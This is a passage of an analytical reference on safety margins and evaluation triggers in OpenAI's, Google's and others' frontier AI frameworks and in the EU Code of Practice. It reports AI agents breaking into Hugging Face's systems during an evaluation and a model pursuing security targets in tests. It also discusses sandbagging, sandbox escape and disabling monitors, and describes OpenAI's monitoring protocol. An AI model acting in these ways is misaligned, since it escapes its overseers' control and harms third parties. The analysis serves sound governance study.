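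The amount of detail in Google's reporting was also in dispute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compared seven companies, rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed. It rated Anthropic's as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations. DeepSeek had reported no such evaluations for its R1 model.

Google has published much more since then. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro was 25 pages long, and its report on Argon was 217. Google said that capabilities were advancing quickly and that handling the risks responsibly required more transparency and accountability. thezvi welcomed the length but found that the report often focused on the wrong details and gave scores without any way to interpret them. He also objected that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on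 others, so that Argon always came out ahead.

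## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from testing intervals to precautionary classification

Neither version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework quantifies the distance between an evaluation trigger and a capability threshold. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on December 18, 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, relied on frequent tests and forecasts. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety margin has come mostly from precautionary classification.

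### A test at every doubling

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI would rate a model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four categories: hacking, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. It would rate the model both with and without safeguards. It would release the model only if the rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was High or lower.

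OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, called the doubling rule great and noted that Anthropic had committed to test only every two doublings. Under the earlier assumptions about growth during testing and enhancements, a twofold interval requires a buffer of 5, instead of the 10 required for a fourfold interval.

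But OpenAI didn't pair its testing interval with a buffer. If the High threshold is at 100 units of effective compute, a model tested at 99 correctly counts as Medium, and the next compute-based test isn't due until 198. Testing at every doubling limits how far a model can overshoot the threshold but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

### Forecasts in place of a distance

OpenAI relied on forecasts for early warning. Its commitments on security, release and further development applied if a model reached a level or if the company forecast that it would. OpenAI said that measures such as hardening security take time, so a dedicated team would study how dangerous capabilities grew with scale and report monthly to the company's leaders.

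In a hypothetical scenario in the framework, the team discovers a much better prompting technique, updates its estimates, and projects that hacking ability will reach Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. OpenAI then stops training that model until it has safeguards that would bring the risk back down to High. At the twelvefold yearly growth assumed earlier, six months of warning equals a buffer of about 3.5. With a twofold interval, this leaves a factor of 1.7 for testing time and enhancements, slightly more than Anthropic's 1.5. The forecast also takes better prompting into account, even though it wouldn't increase training compute.

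This was stronger than Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which no forecast obliged the company to act. But six months was only an illustration. OpenAI didn't commit to forecasting any particular distance ahead, or specify how likely a crossing had to be before it would act. The deadline was also unclear, because OpenAI stops training in the scenario as soon as it accepts the forecast, whereas the rule requires safeguards only "by the time" the model reaches the level. Under the rule, OpenAI could train right up to the threshold, but it would have to know exactly where the threshold is.

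Critics also questioned the thresholds. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, withdrew most of its initial praise because the thresholds seemed too high, which it considered a fatal flaw if true. For example, a model could reach the Critical level in hacking by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects" without human help. A warning issued before a model reached that level could still come long after the model had become very dangerous.

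### Version 2 and its automated tests

In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, leaving High and Critical as the two capability thresholds. The framework now tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards against severe harm during development.

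Testing starts with automated "scalable evaluations". Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an investigation by outside experts. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group.

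An indicative threshold is therefore an evaluation trigger, but OpenAI published neither the scores nor their distance from the capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements, explains that some of the company's evaluations can help rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has.

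This evidence can be uneven. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is over the threshold, and that a model over the threshold passes the test 99% of the time, while a model below it passes 40% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it is over the threshold drops to about 0.2%. If it passes, the chance rises to about 22%, so the developer can't rule out that the model is over the threshold, but it is probably still below.

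Once models start to pass such a test, the developer has to do more expensive research or accept safeguards that may be unnecessary. OpenAI also accounted for models that deliberately underperform. If better elicitation doesn't overcome the underperformance, OpenAI may use a conservative upper estimate of what the model would otherwise have scored.

### What became of the interval

Version 2 drops the rule about doubling effective compute, though the removal is not among the 12 key changes listed in OpenAI's changelog. OpenAI probably dropped the rule because of reasoning models. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A rule based on training compute would miss many of those improvements. But the 2023 framework also required tests after any non-trivial change, so OpenAI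 could have kept the doubling rule as a minimum.

OpenAI now ties its tests to deployments. It tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any internal agent that substantially advances what its models can do. It retests an existing model if a change, such as opening it to fine-tuning, makes the previous assessment out of date. During development, it tests an intermediate version only if its forecasts and threat analysis suggest a possible severe risk before release. The interval between tests is therefore as large as the jump between tested models, as under Google DeepMind's release-based schedule.

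OpenAI still acts on forecasts. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, the company starts working on safeguards before it makes a formal decision. For AI self-improvement, the High threshold also serves as an early trigger for Critical. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI wrote that by this point it needed to have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical would require.

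This kind of earlier trigger is especially useful because one of the two tests for Critical self-improvement measures acceleration that has already happened. It requires AI to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. By the time OpenAI could confirm this, it might already have trained several new generations. The other test, a superhuman research agent, is meant to give earlier notice.

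### Two models treated as High

The first models launched under version 2 were o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI determined that neither reached High in any category. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI announced plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls.

In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software for its user, as High in biology. A model meets that threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had made a comparable decision about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. OpenAI later described such precautionary classifications in the *Frontier Governance Framework* as a safety margin, applied "out of an abundance of caution" even without direct evidence that the model has crossed the threshold.

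The classification required OpenAI to meet its High standard for security and, before release, for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's examples of these safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring requests, and giving some abilities only to trusted users. OpenAI had already announced its preparations in June, so it didn't have to start them when it made the classification.

OpenAI followed a similar sequence for hacking. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* on December 10 that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. It was training models to respond safely to harmful requests and setting up an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in hacking as a precaution. The safeguards combined refusals, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious use, and OpenAI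 strengthened them with each later launch.

About two months passed between the December announcement and the release. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 in that time. The interval was useful for preparation, but OpenAI hadn't promised it, and the framework doesn't guarantee the same notice next time.

The High threshold for hacking also requires safeguards against the model itself during large-scale internal deployment, because a model that is good at hacking might escape its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) or disable the monitoring. But a model can do the same damage while OpenAI is training or testing it.

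### GPT-6 Astra, 25 days from precaution to confirmation

In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests showed a large advance in the hacking ability of an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. On the night of August 6, the company concluded from preliminary evaluations and expert assessments that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

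| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion about Astra | Restrictions on training and use |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security requirements, and monitors all agent tasks |
| August 18 | "May meet" the Critical threshold | Reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run and many other tasks still on hold |
| August 28 | No new conclusion announced | Restarts the large training run |
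| September 1 | "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold | Plans a release, with the most advanced hacking abilities initially available only to selected testers |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the final decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two unreported vulnerabilities.

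OpenAI's experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model built a complete attack that started when someone opened a web file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is much more direct evidence than a high score on a set of exercises. But the Critical definition calls for working attacks on unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or for new end-to-end attack strategies planned and carried out from only a high-level goal. The expert results OpenAI described cover one browser and one operating system, so outsiders still had to trust its judgement that the ability extended to many systems. Version 2 had also lowered the bar from all software projects to many hardened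 critical systems, and these results would have fallen much further short under the older wording.

Astra is an unusually clear example of how long it can take to resolve a doubtful result. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it rises by about 19% in 25 days, so a developer that kept training at that average pace would need *t* to be about 1.2. Effective compute can grow faster during a training run, but 25 days is close to the month that METR and Anthropic allowed for their assessments.

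The 25 days were not a safety buffer below the threshold, though, because the model OpenAI was gathering evidence about may already have been Critical on August 7. The precaution provided time before the release, but perhaps none before the model crossed the threshold. The earlier warning came from the High classification. Six months passed between GPT-5.3-Codex and the first announcement about Astra, the same length as the warning in OpenAI's 2023 scenario.

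OpenAI hadn't finished the preparations that this warning should have prompted. In version 2 of the framework, it wrote that it would halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified standards for safeguards and security at that level. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but hadn't done so by August 18. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work on Astra under stricter controls, and could argue that these controls were the missing standards. But it hadn't written them into the framework, so outsiders couldn't check whether they were enough to end the halt.

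OpenAI also applied the precaution less fully than it had for High. If it had treated Astra entirely as Critical on August 7, it would have had to stop developing the model until the standards existed, which would have been far more disruptive than switching on filters.

### Paused research and blocked work

Only part of the August disruption came from Astra's classification. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI responded with the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and initially stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays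 to frontier research" to the stronger security standards, without separating the effects of the incident from those of the classification.

The August 7 decision did impose some burdens directly. OpenAI had already required monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluations. For Astra, it extended this to all tool use. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This applies the reasoning behind precautionary classification to a single task, which can be stopped without confirmation of a breach.

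OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference (running the models). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes this as a 20% increase in compute overhead during development, which is too broad because the estimate doesn't cover all training compute. OpenAI told The Register that it wouldn't pass the cost directly to customers.

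OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks that don't seem related to hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), users of ChatGPT or Codex may have to review a flagged action. For developers who use the API, the task stops, so a false alarm could end a long-running job with nobody there to approve the next step.

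The stronger safeguards seemed to reduce misuse. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the hacking restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by almost a factor of five. OpenAI didn't give a matching figure for harmless requests that Astra refused, so outsiders can't judge how much legitimate work the safeguards block.

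### Less informative labels

Precautionary classification can obscure what a developer has measured. When OpenAI treats a model as High, the public learns which safeguards apply, but not whether the model is just below the threshold, well above it, or too difficult to assess. On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High threshold. That description doesn't show which models had demonstrably crossed the threshold and which were labeled High as a precaution.

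Having only two thresholds makes this worse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that Low and Medium may have had no practical function, since everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models, but argues that they helped people compare how dangerous models were. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol were both classified as High, so the label didn't show how much closer the newer model was to Critical. OpenAI could keep the precaution and avoid much of the confusion by publishing both the safeguards it applies to each model and its best estimate of the model's capability.

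### Late safeguards and an unfinished revision

The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring that already existed when the company began treating models as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and hadn't applied it to all training and inference with tools. It later tested the safeguards on its public products, which its own agents had lacked, and concluded that they would have prevented the attack.

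In a related criticism of version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had warned that models might undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice, and doubted that OpenAI had a plan or took the problem seriously. Version 2 did require an analysis of misalignment safeguards for models at High or Critical, but the incident showed that a requirement based on deployment could fail to cover dangers that arise during an evaluation.

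OpenAI's tests of Astra were more encouraging. The company took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the incident and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. These results are evidence about one kind of misbehaviour under test conditions, and OpenAI still planned to monitor Astra for unauthorised actions after release.

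On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. OpenAI (2026) had introduced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 28, to explain how its practices met legal requirements, with the Preparedness Framework remaining the foundation. OpenAI had described new parts of its approach by the start of December, but it doesn't appear to have published a version 3 of the Preparedness Framework by then.

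The most detailed account is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026). Models now move from research in closed environments to use by employees and then to release, and OpenAI requires a safety review before each move. It has also introduced safety cases and decided to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI said these requirements slow releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned next version, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

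Reviews between stages reduce the need to predict when a model will cross a threshold, because the model has to meet a standard before it gains wider access. But a model can improve a great deal within the research stage, and OpenAI gave no limit on how much it can improve between reviews. The closed environment therefore has to provide the protection a buffer would otherwise offer, at a stage when OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment.

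Later in November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed new thresholds for the whole industry. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman also cited OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, which they said hurt the company competitively.

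They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is closely related to the prediction error Anthropic proposed in 2023. If the average error per token is 2.0 in natural-logarithm units, perplexity is e², or about 7.4. An error of 1.9 gives about 6.7. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures to encourage a common measure, but they came from internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

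## Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice and in other developers' frameworks

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their own rules on buffers and could change them at will. The European Union has made a safety margin part of its AI regulation but has not specified how large it should be. On July 10, 2025, the EU published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, its main law on AI. In the safety and security chapter, which applies only to developers of the most advanced models, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) ask developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable.

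### What the margin has to cover

Companies that sign the Code define "systemic risk tiers" for each danger, mainly by what a model can do, so a tier is roughly a capability threshold. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. Signatories must set tiers for CBRN weapons, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They may develop, release or use a model only if they judge the risks acceptable with the safety margin included. If they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before going further.

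The margin has to be appropriate for the danger and take account of three kinds of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty | Examples in the Code | Place in the condition *B* ≥ *k·t·e* |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the sources of risk | Capability gains after the assessment | *k*, *t* and the part of *e* that comes from later enhancements |
| Limits of the assessment | Under-elicitation, and how accurate similar assessments have been | The part of *e* that comes from missed ability |
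| Failing safeguards | Someone gets around, disables or subverts them | None |

The last row has no counterpart in the earlier buffers. A buffer below a capability threshold no longer provides a margin once the model crosses the threshold, and the developer then depends on its safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon. If a new jailbreak lowers that to 90, ten times as many attempts get through, even though the model is no more capable. To leave a margin for this, the developer could add a second layer of protection, or release the model only if the risk would be acceptable with the weaker filter.

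Signatories must also keep under-elicitation small. Their testers must use state-of-the-art methods and at least match the skills of the people likely to misuse the model. If a signatory can't find qualified outside evaluators, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it judges the risk, which should mean a wider margin.

### Lighter tests between full assessments

Signatories fully assess a model before releasing it. They repeat the assessment if they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools. They also have to send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, an updated report on each of their most capable released models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

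In between, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points". These determine when a developer tests, not which results oblige it to act, so the spacing between them is an evaluation interval. Signatories can define trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the tools a model can use, or inference compute. Tracking inference compute could catch gains from larger token budgets, which a measure based on pretraining misses.

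Frequent light tests reduce the buffer a developer needs. With 25% growth during testing and a doubling from enhancements, as in the first example, testing at every fourfold increase requires a tenfold buffer, while testing at every 1.5-fold increase requires a 3.75-fold buffer. But the lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigour and elicitation. If they miss a further factor of 2, the required buffer rises to 7.5-fold, which cancels more than half of the reduction.

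The Code sets no maximum distance between trigger points. Signatories must describe and justify their choice, so a developer with a good argument could test rarely. A developer that relied on the six-month rule alone and then took four weeks to test, the minimum the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, would need roughly an eightfold buffer at the average rate of progress Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024.

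### Who signed, and what the Commission can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI signed the safety chapter but not the other two. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares the Code with five developers' policies, including Meta's own framework.

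The Code is voluntary. The Commission has confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, but adherence isn't conclusive proof. Euronews pointed out that Meta, which didn't sign, still has to comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign may use other appropriate methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's safety margin may influence these companies too, because the Commission draws on the Code when it assesses their methods, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains.

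Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also fine developers, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. In November, the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

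These powers can apply directly to the safety margin. A signatory must send the AI Office a report by the time it releases a model, justifying why the risks are acceptable and giving details of the safety margins. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but the interim version must include the justification and the margin details. The public may see much less, because signatories publish only summaries, only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information.

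None of the three developers this reference covers in detail has published a method for sizing its margin. In July 2026, OpenAI set out how its practices fit the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but the margin it describes is precautionary classification, which has no size. Google DeepMind places its alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than its CCLs, and Anthropic's current policy specifies no margin. Any of them may have given the AI Office more detail privately.

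### Naver's intervals and Magic's coding test

Some other developers have set an evaluation interval or an early trigger. Naver, a South Korean internet company, planned in its 2024 framework to evaluate its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if they had grown sixfold, using computation as a rough measure of growth. Google DeepMind chose the same intervals that year. But Naver, like OpenAI with its doubling rule, doesn't appear to have paired its intervals with a buffer.

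Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose an early trigger that was easy to measure. METR notes that the company committed to evaluate frontier coding models for dangerous capabilities before deploying them. Magic's 2024 policy set the trigger for its full evaluations at 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of the time, scored 48.8% on problems from that spring. Magic could therefore put off the full evaluations until its own model was about as good at programming as the leading ones.

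This is reasonable for a company that is catching up. If larger developers have tested stronger models and found them safe enough to release, a weaker one is probably safe too. The buffer comes from other companies' evaluations, so it shrinks as the company approaches the frontier and disappears if the company takes the lead.

### How a cheap benchmark works as a buffer

METR's template for smaller developers applies the same idea to several dangers. The company picks public benchmarks, sets a maximum score for each, and treats its model as safe from catastrophic risk only while the model scores below every maximum. Once the model reaches any maximum, the company begins full evaluations and repeats them at every fourfold increase in effective compute and every six months. METR mentions a safety margin for the full evaluations but does not specify its size.

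One of the template's examples is BioLP-Bench, which tests how well a model understands laboratory protocols. The average expert scores 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 scored 33%, and GPT-4o scored 20%. A company might set its trigger at 15%. A model below that score does worse on the test than a model already in wide public use, and it probably can't guide anyone through the much harder work of making a weapon. The buffer is the difference in difficulty between understanding protocols and making a weapon. The test also takes few enough resources to repeat throughout a training run, which keeps *k* small.

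METR acknowledges that simple benchmarks are "only an approximate proxy" for dangerous abilities. They can go wrong in several ways:

- **Specialised training.** A model trained mainly on genetic sequences could be dangerous in biology and still do badly on general tests. METR's template therefore doesn't allow models with special training on chemical or biological data to rely on the cheap tests.
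- **Uneven abilities.** The small reasoning model o1-mini scored 7.6% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, while GPT-4o scored 39%. A company that used only SimpleQA would have missed o1-mini's strengths in reasoning, which is why the model has to stay below every limit.
- **Refusals.** The template's reference score for o1 on BioLP-Bench comes from a version with safeguards, which had one attempt at each question. The underlying model may have been able to do better, so a trigger just below 33% could be too high.
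- **Saturation.** On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, three leading models scored between 85.7% and 91.8%. A trigger near the top of the scale can't separate models whose dangerous abilities may differ a great deal.

Like Google's alert for hacking, a cheap benchmark also gives only one warning.

The Code similarly lets a signatory skip some requirements, such as outside evaluations, if its model scores no higher on light benchmarks than a "safe reference model" and no other known difference would materially increase the risk. The signatory must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for what it doesn't know about the reference model. This margin is easier to estimate than the distance to a dangerous model, because both models exist and the signatory can run the same tests on each.

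Two conditions make the shortcut safer than a simple comparison with a competitor's published scores. First, the signatory needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it will rarely have for a rival's closed model. Second, the reference model must have gone through a full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared, so a company usually can't build a chain of models, each slightly stronger than the last, without fully assessing any of them.

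### California and New York

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act appears to require a safety margin. Both laws make large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, this includes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A developer could apparently place its evaluation trigger exactly at the capability threshold and still comply.

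SB 53 still affects companies that choose to have a buffer, because they must follow the framework they publish and justify any material change to it. Google DeepMind removed a published figure in 2025, apparently without giving a reason. A company that did the same now would probably have to explain why. The law may also discourage companies from publishing a number, since a vague promise is easier to keep. Signatories to the EU Code of Practice must similarly record how and why they update their frameworks.

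### A duty without a number

A fixed numerical margin would suit the Code poorly. Enhancements improve some abilities far more than others, Anthropic couldn't measure its own sixfold buffer with confidence, and a margin set in effective compute can't account for safeguards that fail. A duty with no fixed number lets the developer address each of these problems and doesn't go out of date when training methods change.

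The disadvantage is that almost any margin can look appropriate to the company that chose it. GovAI finds that developers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and formats make the results hard to compare. If one company describes its margin as ten points on a test and another as three months of progress, the AI Office can't easily tell which is larger. With a fixed number, anyone could at least see when a company had fallen short of it or removed it.

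Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers can decide what counts as safe, or as conclusive evidence, without having to disclose these judgements as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism applies less to the safety margin than to other choices, because signatories already have to describe the margin to the AI Office, but it applies fully to what the public can see.

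The AI Office can also make an open-ended duty more specific. It chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the Code. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, it told the taskforce in July 2026 that companies may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. These clauses let a developer accept more risk because similar models are already available. A company that used them freely could remove its own safety margin whenever a competitor released a dangerous model. The AI Office could give similar guidance on how to calculate a margin.

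The Code requires safety margins to account for the historical accuracy of similar assessments, among other things. A developer could start by retesting its models six months after each assessment and recording how much more capable they turned out to be. Suppose the difference was equivalent to less than a doubling of effective compute in nine of ten cases and a fivefold increase in the tenth. A twofold margin would have failed once in ten times, and the AI Office could ask whether that is acceptable when the risk is a biological weapon. Ten cases are too few to settle the matter. Even if a margin chosen in advance had held all ten times, its true failure rate could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. But a margin set this way would at least have evidence behind it, unlike Anthropic's sixfold buffer.
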